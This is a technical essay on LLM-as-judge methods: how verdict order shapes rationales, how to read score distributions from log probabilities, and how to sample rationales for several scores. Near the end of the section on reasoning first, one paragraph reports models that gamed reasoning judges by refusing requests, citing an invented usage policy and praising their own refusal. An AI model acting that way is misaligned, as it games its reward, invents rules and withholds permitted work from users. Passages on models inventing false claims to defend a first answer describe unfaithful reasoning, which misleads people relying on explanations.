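An essay also differs from a list of arbitrary numbers because it has qualities that affect the judge's probabilities before any verdict exists, and a rationale can report those qualities. But the experiment shows a limit for every judge that samples its verdict. Some runs give Essay 1 a 3 and others a 4, but the judge is in the same state in all of them until it picks the score. A rationale might correctly explain why 3 was the most probable score, but not why one run produced a 3 and another a 4, because only the random draw differed. If the writer of Essay 1 is told that thin evidence "ruled out" a 4, that statement is false even if it describes the essay well.

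Greedy decoding leaves more to explain, because the judge reports a 3 when 3 has the highest probability. In its rationale, the judge could in principle explain why 3 was more probable than the other scores.

### Defending a mistake, then and now

In the closest match to an ordinary verdict-first rationale, a model answers a question in its first word and then has to justify the answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in one step, such as whether a large number is prime. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When the answer was wrong, they made false claims to support it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and falsely claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

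The researchers then asked the same models about the invented claims in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 87%. The models had apparently made claims they could identify as false to stay consistent with their first word. Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing.

Both models are long out of date, and later work supports only part of that account. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) collected 111 answers in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. When they corrected the wrong fact and let the model continue from there, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so what the models wrote next depended on what they had already stated.

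However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they were not suppressing something they knew. The obscure questions made this result almost inevitable, and one small model supplied 72 of the answers. Still, the comparison is a useful warning that a rationale that changes with the verdict shows that the verdict matters, but does not show that the judge secretly held a different view.

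Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the two questions apart by choosing errors that models can recognise. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. His measure, the blind spot, is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

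A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, even though some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. A model with that blind spot that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message would recover from only 28.4% of those in its own reply. The few closed models that could be tested did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 still had a blind spot of 41.4%.

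Placing an error at the start of the model's reply is forced decoding, the same operation as typing a score into a judge's output. Tsui's experiment is therefore closer than Wu's to the situation of a judge that gives its verdict first, even though Tsui's tasks were arithmetic and logic. The result also fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding, since models in both studies were more willing to reject an answer that was not presented as their own.

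Models trained to reason at length had only a small blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which often show the writer stopping to correct a mistake, whereas conventional examples rarely do. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the other models' blind spot by 89% on average, so they could correct themselves but seldom did.

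Reasoning training does not fully prevent a model from defending a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accepted half of Wu's false attributions when its first turn contained only a label. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered models towards a wrong answer by altering their internal states as they generated text. Some of the resulting reasoning relied on invented premises, and some started from true premises but reached an answer that did not follow from them. A careful reader can spot the second kind more easily because the stated reasons do not support the conclusion.

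A model that corrects itself can be both useful and inconvenient to someone who wants a judge to argue for a score it did not choose. It may write "Wait, this is closer to a 3" halfway through a rationale for a 4, whereas a model with a large blind spot may argue for a 1 without hesitation. Tsui's figures make it hard to predict how often judges would do either, because the errors he tested had a right answer, while the judge would have given Essay 1 a 4 in 38 runs out of 100.

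## Measuring how much probability the unchosen options had

To find out whether a verdict needs more than one rationale, a developer first has to recover the judgment distribution. The method depends on how the judge writes its options and on which probabilities the model's provider makes available.

### Reading the option tokens

The simplest case is a score that fits in one token, as in Thelwall and Yang's study. More than one token can spell the same option, such as "yes" and "YES", or a "3" with and without a space before it. For yes-or-no judges, *Auditing the Judge* adds up the tokens that spell each option, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. The same method works for any number of options. If $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $V_k$ is the set of tokens that spell option $k$,

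$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_k} q(v)}{\sum_{j} \sum_{v \in V_j} q(v)}.$$

Suppose the raw totals for Essay 1 were 0.019, 0.095, 0.437, 0.361 and 0.038 for the scores 1 to 5. They add up to 0.95, and dividing each by 0.95 gives 0.02, 0.10, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.04. The remaining 0.05 belonged to tokens that are not scores. The 0.95 is worth keeping alongside the distribution, because a low total means the judge was probably about to write something other than a score.

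Rescaling means dividing each probability by the total, but it is easy to apply softmax by mistake. Softmax exponentiates its inputs before dividing, which is right for log probabilities but wrong for probabilities. The scoring formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies softmax to probabilities and, taken literally, would turn Essay 2's 0.97 for a 3 into 0.40.

If the judge explains itself before scoring, its text may contain digits other than the score, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that handle images as well as text, takes the first valid digit after "Score:". Wang, Zhang and Choi also rely on the required format where they can, and otherwise use the last position at which the options together have more than half the probability. If there is no such position, they record the lowest score, or a tie. This default may do little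 harm to a benchmark average, but it would give an essay a 1 because the method couldn't find the score. A developer who plans to explain individual scores should mark such cases as missing.

Commercial services that provide log probabilities often return them for only the 20 most probable tokens. That is usually enough for a five-point scale but too few for a 100-point scale. When a score was missing from Gemini 2.5 Flash's top 20, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* gave it a probability of 0.00001. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of samples, and using other small values instead made no measurable difference. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list, so the last token's probability is an upper limit.

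Open models that a developer runs locally have no such cap, but setup errors can distort the measured probabilities. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes scripts that accidentally gave three of ten models a second start-of-text token. Removing the extra token raised Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score for judging code from 0.354 to 0.580, where F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

### When the judge was about to write something else

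Some judges do not start with a verdict even when the prompt requires one. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five small open models to compare two responses and answer with exactly one character. On a benchmark of difficult technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs.

A program can still compare the probabilities of the two permitted letters on those pairs, and the result will look like a judgment. If the letters have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33. Villuri and colleagues examined 924 such pairs. When they picked the more probable letter, swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. In all but two of the 829 reversals, the more probable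 letter was the one for whichever response came first. Accuracy was close to chance on these pairs with either method, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the problem.

One possible remedy is to start the judge's response with "Score:" and read the next token. Wang, Zhang and Choi did something similar with their smaller models. Villuri and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it, and they recommend reporting how often the judge starts with a verdict on its own.

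In the same study, a judge sometimes opened with one letter but concluded in favor of the other. This happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge started with a verdict. In those cases, the first-token probabilities describe a verdict that the judge later abandoned.

### Options that span several tokens

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score answers for coherence from 0 to 100. A check before any scoring showed that the model wrote its scores one digit at a time. Averaging the numbers at the first token position, weighted by their probabilities, would therefore have recorded an 85 as an 8. Every answer would have fallen below the study's cut-off of 50, and the program would have raised no error.

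The solution is to score the whole option by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, including whatever marks the end of the number:

$$P(85) = P(\text{8}) \times P(\text{5} \mid \text{8}) \times P(\text{end} \mid \text{85}).$$

The end marker separates an 8 from an 85, or a 1 from a 10. Suppose a judge on a ten-point scale starts with "1" with probability 0.30, then writes "0" 90% of the time and stops otherwise. The score 10 has a probability of 0.27 and the score 1 has 0.03, but a reading based on the first token alone would give the whole 0.30 to the score 1. For options in words, the developer can use forced decoding to make the judge output each one, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Averaging over the number of tokens would be a mistake here, because it favours long options whose last words are easy to predict.

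Using single letters or digits as labels avoids most of this work, but the choice of labels can change the judge's behaviour. Qwen3-8B started with a verdict on 51% of pairs when Villuri and colleagues labelled the responses X and Y, and on 68% when they used 1 and 2.

Probabilities on long scales are also harder to interpret. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of five and 0.002 to each number next to a multiple of five. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this difference largely to a bias towards certain tokens. The difference between a low probability for 84 and a high one for 85 is therefore weak evidence about the text. A short scale makes it easier to decide which scores deserve a rationale.

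### Which services return log probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its probabilities. Commercial services give less access, especially for reasoning models. OpenAI warns in its API reference page *Create chat completion* that available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Users in a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message that these models do not support log probabilities.

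As a partial exception, a user reported in January 2026 in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that both models returned log probabilities with reasoning effort set to "none". The list came back empty if the developer also required the answer in a fixed data format, as is common for judges. OpenAI also offers the "none" setting for GPT-5.6, so that model is worth testing too.

Google now supports log probabilities inconsistently. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them but Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Users of Google's cloud service report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests stopped working from one day to the next, and one says that version 2.5 stopped as well. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions"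 API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another user reports that Google's newer Interactions interface had no setting for log probabilities. Hsiao notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log probabilities.

Most of this evidence comes from users' reports, some of which conflict. A developer should test the exact model, interface and output format before designing a system around log probabilities, and have a fallback ready.

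### Counting repeated verdicts

The fallback is to run the judge many times at temperature 1 and count its verdicts. A lower temperature would overstate the probability of the most likely score. Thelwall and Yang found that token probabilities closely matched repeated scores, which suggests that the two methods should broadly agree when the judge gives its score first. If the judge reasons before scoring, the counts average over different lines of reasoning, whereas the token probabilities from a single run depend on the reasoning in that run.

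With $n$ runs, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the 4 on Essay 1, that is about 11 percentage points after 20 runs and 5 after 100. Small probabilities are harder to detect. An option that never appears in 20 runs could still have a probability of 0.14, because an option with that probability would be absent from all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

Telling a close verdict from a clear one takes far fewer runs than estimating each probability precisely. Ten runs would all return a 3 about 74% of the time for Essay 2, but less than 0.05% of the time for Essay 1.

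### Comparisons in both orders

For a pairwise comparison, the developer reads the judge's probability distribution in each presentation order, matches the options to the responses they refer to, and averages the two distributions. Suppose a judge that cannot give ties gives "A is better" a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, so a developer who keeps only the verdicts would have to record a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.625 for A.

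Wang, Zhang and Choi tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that could choose either response or a tie. Taking the most probable verdict from each of two distributions and then combining those verdicts was 56.7% accurate on RewardBench. Averaging the distributions first and then taking the most probable verdict was 73.1% accurate.

*TrustJudge* adds the probabilities from the two orders in the same way, and counts how often a judge's preferences among four responses contradict each other. For GPT-4o, the share of groups of four with a contradiction fell from 11.7% to 2.8%. Some of this improvement comes from having fewer ties, because the method it replaced recorded every conflict between the two orders as a tie, and such ties can create contradictions. GPT-4o's agreement with human-checked labels rose by less, from 78.7% to 81.5%.

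Averaging over the two presentation orders gives 0.50 both for a judge that gives each response 0.50 in either order and for one that gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first. This is a good reason to keep the distribution from each order as well as the average.

### What the mode leaves out

The probabilities of the unchosen options often contain useful information about which text is better. This is the main reason the mean of the judgment distribution usually beat the mode in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments. When Llama-3.1-8B scored single responses on RewardBench without reasoning, the mean was 79.3% accurate and the mode 72.2%.

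Ties explain nearly all of that gap. The mode tied on 35% of pairs, and each tie counts as half a correct answer. The mean was right on 69% of those pairs, and this difference accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points between the two methods. On the other pairs, they were about equally accurate. Even on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 24% of pairs.

Even small probabilities on low scores can be informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried giving each text the lowest score for which the judge's combined probability on that score and all lower ones was at least 1%. For Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, this method was 79.2% accurate, compared with 71.9% for using the most likely score. With GPT-4o the improvement was only half a percentage point, so the method may mainly help weaker judges.

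Later work supports the general finding but suggests that more elaborate methods add little. *TrustJudge* measures how often the scores a judge gives responses separately disagree with its direct comparisons of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, they disagreed in 23.3% of cases with ordinary scores, 15.8% with an earlier method that also used the probabilities, and 14.9% with *TrustJudge*'s probability-weighted scores.

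In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that means usually agreed with human ratings better than modes did. They used six small judges, including some newer models. They then trained a program to combine the judges' whole distributions, weighting the judges differently for each text. Across 16 combinations of dataset and scale, the program's rank correlation with human ratings was on average 0.039 higher than that of the best single judge. The improvement was not statistically significant on the ten combinations they tested first.

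Pooling judges also complicates the rationales, because each judge's rationale explains only part of the pooled score. Liu and colleagues multiply the judges' probabilities together, after raising each to a power set by that judge's weight, so one judge can nearly eliminate an option. If two equally weighted judges assign probabilities of 0.38 and 0.001 to a score of 4, the simple average is about 0.19, but the geometric mean is about 0.02 before rescaling.

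### What a divided distribution may mean

A probability of 0.38 for a 4 could mean that the judge is unsure which score is right, or that both scores are reasonable. A rubric that requires "adequate evidence" might support a 3 if evidence means cited sources, and a 4 if examples count. Guerdan and colleagues, who study how to validate LLM judges, call this rating indeterminacy. If only one score is right, a rationale for a 4 may justify the wrong score. If both are reasonable, it may be as sound as the rationale for a 3, provided it makes clear which reading of the rubric it uses.

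The probabilities alone cannot separate these cases, but a clearer rubric may help. If changing "adequate evidence" to "at least two cited sources" moves nearly all the probability to one score, the ambiguous wording probably caused much of the split.

If judges' distributions reflected reasonable disagreement among people, they would be wider for texts on which people disagree more. Wang, Zhang and Choi found only a weak relationship. On MT-Bench, the rank correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's distribution and the spread of human judgments was between 0.19 and 0.27. On HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate each response, the correlation was 0.36 for correctness but close to zero for verbosity.

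They also found that a judge's full distribution resembled the range of human ratings more closely than a single score did in HelpSteer2, but this was hardly ever true for the comparisons in MT-Bench. None of these judges was trained or instructed to reproduce human disagreement, so a judge built for that purpose might do better. With an ordinary judge, the 0.38 for Essay 1 is not a reliable prediction that 38% of readers would give it a 4.

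The shape of the distribution can also be misleading. If half the readers gave an essay a 2 and half gave it a 5, an accurate distribution would have two peaks. GPT-4o's distributions on a nine-point scale almost never had two peaks, so a single peak is weak evidence that readers would agree.

### When one rationale is enough

A reasonable rule is to write a single rationale if the options had a combined probability of at least 0.90 before rescaling and the verdict has at least 0.90 after it. In a comparison, the same response should meet this threshold in both orders. The 0.90 threshold is a convention rather than a research finding. A stricter one makes sense if a neighbouring score would change the outcome, for example if 4 is the pass mark.

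Essay 2 passes because the judge gave its verdict of 3 a probability of 0.97, so a rationale for that score is enough. Essay 1 fails by a wide margin because the judge gave a 3 a probability of 0.46 and a 4 a probability of 0.38, so the student who wrote it should also see a case for at least one other score.

When a result is near the limit, the developer should average the probabilities from several requests. In Thelwall and Yang's study, one article's probability of a 3\* varied between 82% and 92%, so it would pass on some requests and fail on others. If a service doesn't return log probabilities, the equivalent test is to run the judge 20 times and require at least 18 identical verdicts. Essay 2 would pass this test about 98% of the time, and Essay 1 almost never.

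## Writing the rationale before the verdict

The obvious remedy is to reverse the order. If the judge writes its rationale first, the rationale cannot depend on a verdict that does not exist yet, and the reasons have a chance to influence the score. If $x'$ is a prompt that asks for the rationale first,

$$p(r, y \mid x') = p(r \mid x')\, p(y \mid x', r).$$

When the judge writes its rationale first, the score depends on the rationale rather than the other way around. The judge picks its score with the rationale in its context, so the probabilities at the score token depend on the particular rationale it happened to write as well as on the essay.

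### How one rationale narrows the distribution

Suppose a rationale-first judge writes one of two rationales for Essay 1, each half the time. One dwells on the thin evidence and the other on the clear thesis. The judge then scores the essay with these probabilities:

| Rationale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 2.80 |
| Clear thesis | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 3.84 |
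| Average of the two | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 3.32 |

The average is Essay 1's judgment distribution, but no single run shows it. A developer who sees a probability of 0.06 for a 4 after the thin-evidence rationale would conclude that a 4 was never close to being chosen, even though it is the most probable score after the other rationale.

The law of total variance describes what a single run hides:

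$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R]).$$

The first term is the average variance of the score once the judge has written its rationale. The second is the variance between the mean scores that different rationales lead to. For Essay 1, the total of 0.62 splits into 0.35 and 0.27, and a developer can see only the first part in one run. The standard deviation drops from 0.79 points to about 0.59, although the scores still vary as much over many runs. This narrowing of the judgment distribution after the judge writes its rationale is called sharpening. Greedy decoding of the rationale makes the problem worse because the judge writes the same rationale nearly every time, so repeating the request does not reveal the second term.

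The law applies to distributions under a single prompt. "Score, then explain" and "explain, then score" are two different prompts, so the judgment distribution under the second, averaged over all rationales, need not equal the judgment distribution under the first. The chain rule would guarantee a match only if the model assigned the same joint probabilities to rationales and verdicts in both orders, and nothing in its training ensures that.

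Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in everyday conflicts described on Reddit. Some structured prompts asked for the verdict first and others for the explanation first. Verdicts agreed across these prompts only 67.6% of the time, whereas repeating the same prompt changed a model's verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. The prompts may also have differed in where the instructions appeared, so the order of verdict and explanation may explain only part of the disagreement.

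### Sharpening in LLM judges

Wang and colleagues measured the width of the judgment distribution with and without a short explanation before the verdict. They rescaled the judgment options to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the standard deviation over all the texts. When GPT-4o scored single texts on RewardBench, the average was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, or 0.82 and 0.31 points on their nine-point scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, Essay 1 has a standard deviation of 0.20 and Essay 2 has one of 0.04, so GPT-4o's distributions with an explanation were, on average, about as narrow as Essay 2's.

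When the judge wrote its explanation before its verdict, the probability distribution over its judgment options narrowed in all twelve combinations of two models, three judging formats and two benchmarks. The most extreme case was GPT-4o choosing between two responses on RewardBench, where the spread fell from 0.065 to 0.002. A judge this certain puts almost no probability on the option it didn't choose, so its log probabilities after the explanation are of little use for finding close calls.

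Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing of the score distribution to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. They decoded greedily, so they had only one rationale per text and could not distinguish two possibilities. The judge's scores may still vary as much as before, but mostly from one possible rationale to another. Or asking for reasoning may have moved the judge towards one score whichever rationale it writes. Sampling many rationales for each text and averaging the resulting score distributions would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the average is about as wide as the distribution without a rationale, the first is probably right.

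A rationale that narrows the judge's options before the verdict does no harm if the judge has worked something out in writing it. *ERR+* (2026) found that when models solved mathematics problems, their uncertainty about the next token fell more sharply during correct solutions than during incorrect ones. But the paper measured uncertainty across every token of the reasoning, not uncertainty about a verdict, and the problems had one right answer.

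When four models scored single texts on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean score by an average of 6.5 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the mode by only 1.4. The explanations therefore mostly hurt developers who use the probabilities. For GPT-4o, the mode was slightly more accurate with an explanation (85.1%) than without one (84.0%). In listwise judging, GPT-4o ranked seven responses more accurately when it wrote the list directly (86.1%) than when it first compared the responses in pairs (82.2%), a step that Wang and colleagues liken to reasoning.

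Explanations also made severe position bias more common in pairwise comparisons. This makes averaging the two presentation orders less useful, because when a judge puts nearly all its probability on whichever response comes first, the average barely reflects the quality of the texts.

### Where reasoning first helps

Leaving out the explanation can also make a judge much less accurate. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model specialised in judging, compared pairs of responses on MT-Bench with 75.4% accuracy when it wrote an explanation first and 33.4% when it did not. Guessing would have scored 50%, so without the explanation the judge tended to pick the response that people had rejected. Yet when the same model scored responses one at a time, dropping the explanation raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 81.6%. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two texts is hard for small models, so the benefit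 of reasoning outweighs the loss of information from the distribution.

Their results have limits, most of which they acknowledge. They tried one reasoning prompt per format, did not optimise it, and never combined several reasoning runs. The models date from 2024 and were not trained in long reasoning. No prompt asked for a rationale after the verdict, so the experiment does not compare the two orders.

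*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-32B as a judge to rate texts from 0 to 2. The model's ratings agreed better with people's when it gave the score before the explanation. Stopping after the score also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. This is only one judge on one task, but it shows that explaining before scoring, though it looks more deliberate, is not always more accurate.

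Other recent results favour reasoning, though less for strong judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks whether a judge's separate scores for two answers agree with its direct comparison of them. On easy pairs, most judges were less consistent when they answered without an explanation. On hard pairs, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly.

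Training may close much of the gap between judges that reason first and judges that score directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well smaller Qwen3 judges agreed with scores from 0 to 9 given by a reference judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b. Before any further training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model agreed better when they reasoned first. The smallest often skipped its reasoning even when told to use it. The researchers then trained some judges to predict the reference scores directly and others to reason first, and the difference in agreement became much smaller.

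Agreement does not show how widely the judges' scores were distributed, but the training gives a reason to expect narrow distributions. In its last stage, the reasoning judges earned a reward that fell with the squared distance between the score they sampled and the reference score $s$. The expected squared distance is the variance of the judge's score plus the squared gap between its mean and $s$. So if two judges have the same mean score, the one whose scores vary less earns more on average, and a judge that is uncertain between a 3 and a 4 does best by always giving the same score. The effect may be small, since Liu, Yu and colleagues found that this stage mainly taught the judges to format their answers properly.

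These judges could still be fooled despite their reasoning. When the researchers trained other models to get high scores from them, the models learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy, and describe their own refusal as appropriate. The reference judge, which also reasons before scoring, rated these outputs highly.

Writing first can help a judge choose an option that it would otherwise neglect. *Cherry-pick Override*, a 2026 study of fact-checking, gave judges evidence for and against a claim and allowed them to answer "conflicting". Four recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, still chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims whose correct label was "conflicting". Having judges break the claim into parts before the verdict reduced these errors for three of four judges, but corrected only about half of their wrong verdicts. For the strongest judge,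 most of the improvement was accompanied by wrong answers of "conflicting" when the evidence was one-sided.

### Reasons that come first and do not decide

A rationale written before the verdict can influence it, but may not. After reading an essay, the judge may already be likely to give it a 3, and then write a rationale that fits that score. It may also write a rationale that supports one score and then give another.

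*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) documents the second pattern in question answering, where users pressed models to abandon correct answers. On three sets of questions, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still reached the right answer in 50% to 55% of the cases where its final answer first changed to a wrong one. A judge under no pressure may well be more consistent, but reasoning written before a decision can still fail to determine it, so a developer should at least check that the rationale and the score match.

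Reasoning models complicate the distinction between the two orders. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, notes that models which always reason before answering cannot give a quick verdict. When limited to ten tokens, they used all ten on reasoning and never reached a verdict. Asking such a model for "the score, then an explanation" changes only the visible reply. The score still depends on reasoning that the user may never see, and the explanation depends on both that reasoning and the score. The explanation is a verdict-first rationale from a model that had already settled on its verdict while reasoning, so it has the drawbacks of both orders.

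### Quoting the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues designed a stricter version of rationale-first judging, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, and quotes the passage that supports each note. It may not edit these notes. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The totals determine the verdict, and the closing justification must refer to the notes.

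To test the method, the researchers falsely told five small open models which summary came from a language model and which came from an older program that extracts sentences. After the verdict, they gave the models the correct sources. When the models gave a verdict first and then a brief explanation, they changed the verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. With Proof-Before-Preference, they changed it in 5% to 22%.

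If each rate covers about 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would be under three percentage points, so sampling error does not explain a difference that large. But Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how much a reworded prompt would change the rates.

Ties are a more serious problem for the comparison. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. When no labels were shown, Proof-Before-Preference answered "tie" for 82% to 94% of pairs. The direct judges never did, although their prompt allowed it. A judge that calls a tie before and after the correction has not changed its verdict, so much of the improvement may come from recognising ties. Recognising them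 is a merit on these pairs, but it does not show that quoted evidence would keep a judge's verdicts stable when the two options really differ.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. The direct judges built on Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B preferred the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, both with the false labels and with the correct ones. Yet the same judges reportedly changed their verdicts in 76% and 82% of cases after the correction. They received the correction as a follow-up to an earlier verdict, which might have affected them differently from a fresh prompt, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

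Tapwal and colleagues also tested a "structured reasoning" prompt, under which verdicts changed in 76% to 82% of cases. They describe the judge as reasoning through a list of criteria before giving its verdict, but the template they print asks for the verdict first and the explanation second. If the judges received that template, the result is not evidence against writing the rationale first. If the judges did reason first, the result suggests that this doesn't help unless they also have to quote their evidence.

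They also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with average "drift" values of 0.75 to 0.81. Their formula for comparing two explanations is

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the numerical vectors that represent the two texts. A drift of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, and 0.81 requires −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have a clearly positive cosine, because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary. In the paper's tests with padded or overconfident summaries, drift ranged from 0.08 to 0.28, which is far more plausible. The higher values probably come from a different calculation, and they should not count as evidence that the judges rewrote their reasons.

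### Grouping many rationales by verdict

A developer who wants to see reasons for more than one score can sample many rationale-first runs at temperature 1 and group the rationales by final score. For Essay 1, one group would hold the rationales that ended in a 3, another those that ended in a 4, and so on. Because the judge writes each rationale before giving a score, none of them is written to justify a score already given.

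The sampling step is the same as in self-consistency, a method from 2023. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) describes that method as sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the majority answer, which improves accuracy on reasoning problems. Self-consistency discards the minority answers, whereas the purpose of sampling here is to collect them.

By Bayes' rule, the rationales in the pile for score $k$ are draws from

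$$p(r \mid x', y = k) = \frac{p(r \mid x')\, p(k \mid x', r)}{p(k \mid x')}.$$

How common a rationale is in the pile for $k$ depends on how often the judge writes it and how often a $k$ follows it. A pile can therefore include rationales that usually lead to another score. In the example with two rationales, about 22% of the 3s follow the rationale that praises the thesis, which usually leads to a 4. Someone who drew one rationale at random from the pile for 3 could easily show the student an argument for a 4. If log probabilities are available, it is safer to choose a rationale after which the judge gave the pile's score a high probability.

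Log probabilities also improve the estimate of the judgment distribution, because the developer can average the score probabilities over all the runs instead of counting verdicts. One run with each of the two rationales would recover Essay 1's distribution exactly, while the two verdicts alone would give very little information about it. This advantage disappears if the judge states its score in the rationale, because after "this essay merits a 3", the final digit mostly repeats that score, with a probability near 1.

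The drawback is the number of runs. If an option has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - (1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}.$$

If Essay 1's probabilities also held for the rationale-first prompt, the unchosen options would need the following:

| Score | Probability | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs |
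|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 7 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 29 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 74 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 149 | 18% |

Ten runs is a realistic number. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) scored each student's answer to a physics question ten times with each model, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 15 runs per dilemma for a sample of 200. This many runs works well when a judge is closely split between two scores. For Essay 1, seven runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one rationale for a 3 and one for a 4, which may be all the writer needs.

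Repeated runs may produce too few rationales for the rarer verdicts, and one rationale may not be typical of those given for the same verdict. A 95% chance of at least three rationales for a 2 would take 61 runs. Token use rises in proportion to the number of runs, as *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) points out for reasoning models, where each run can be long. That paper also describes diminishing returns from majority voting, since the leading answer is often clear after a few runs. Later runs remain just as useful when looking for a rare verdict, because the hundredth is as likely to produce a 1 as the first. At 150 tokens per judgment, 149 runs would use about 22,000 tokens on a single essay and still leave a 5% chance of no rationale for a 1. Forced decoding can produce one in a single run, but only by putting the verdict before the rationale again.

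## Writing one rationale for each judgment option

Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of forced decoding in one sentence, proposing to "decode several rationales, each conditioned on a different judgment option", but they did not test it or work out the details. Putting the verdict first does less harm in this design because each rationale is meant to depend on its option, and the developer separately records that option's probability.

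### The procedure

1. Read the judgment distribution from a verdict-first prompt, before the judge has written any rationale.
2. Choose the options that deserve a rationale.
3. For each of them, restart from the same prompt, write the option into the judge's reply, and let the judge continue.
4. Keep the runs separate, so that the judge never sees one rationale while writing another.
5. Store each rationale with its option and that option's original probability.

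If $S$ is the set of chosen options, the developer draws

$$r_k \sim p(r \mid x, y = k) \quad \text{for each } k \in S$$

and stores $r_k$ with $k$ and $p(k \mid x)$. Each rationale comes from one component of the mixture described earlier. Ordinary sampling leaves it to chance how often each component turns up. Drawing from every component on purpose and attaching its known weight is a form of stratified sampling.

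Step 3 should use the same prompt that produced the distribution. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested often changed their verdicts when the prompt was structured differently, so a probability read from one prompt may not apply to a rationale written under another. The forced text should also match what the judge would have written, including any space before the digit. The rationale for the verdict can come from the first run, since the judge is in the same state whether the 3 was typed or generated. All the rationales need the same decoding settings and length limit, or the verdict may look better supported only because its rationale is longer.

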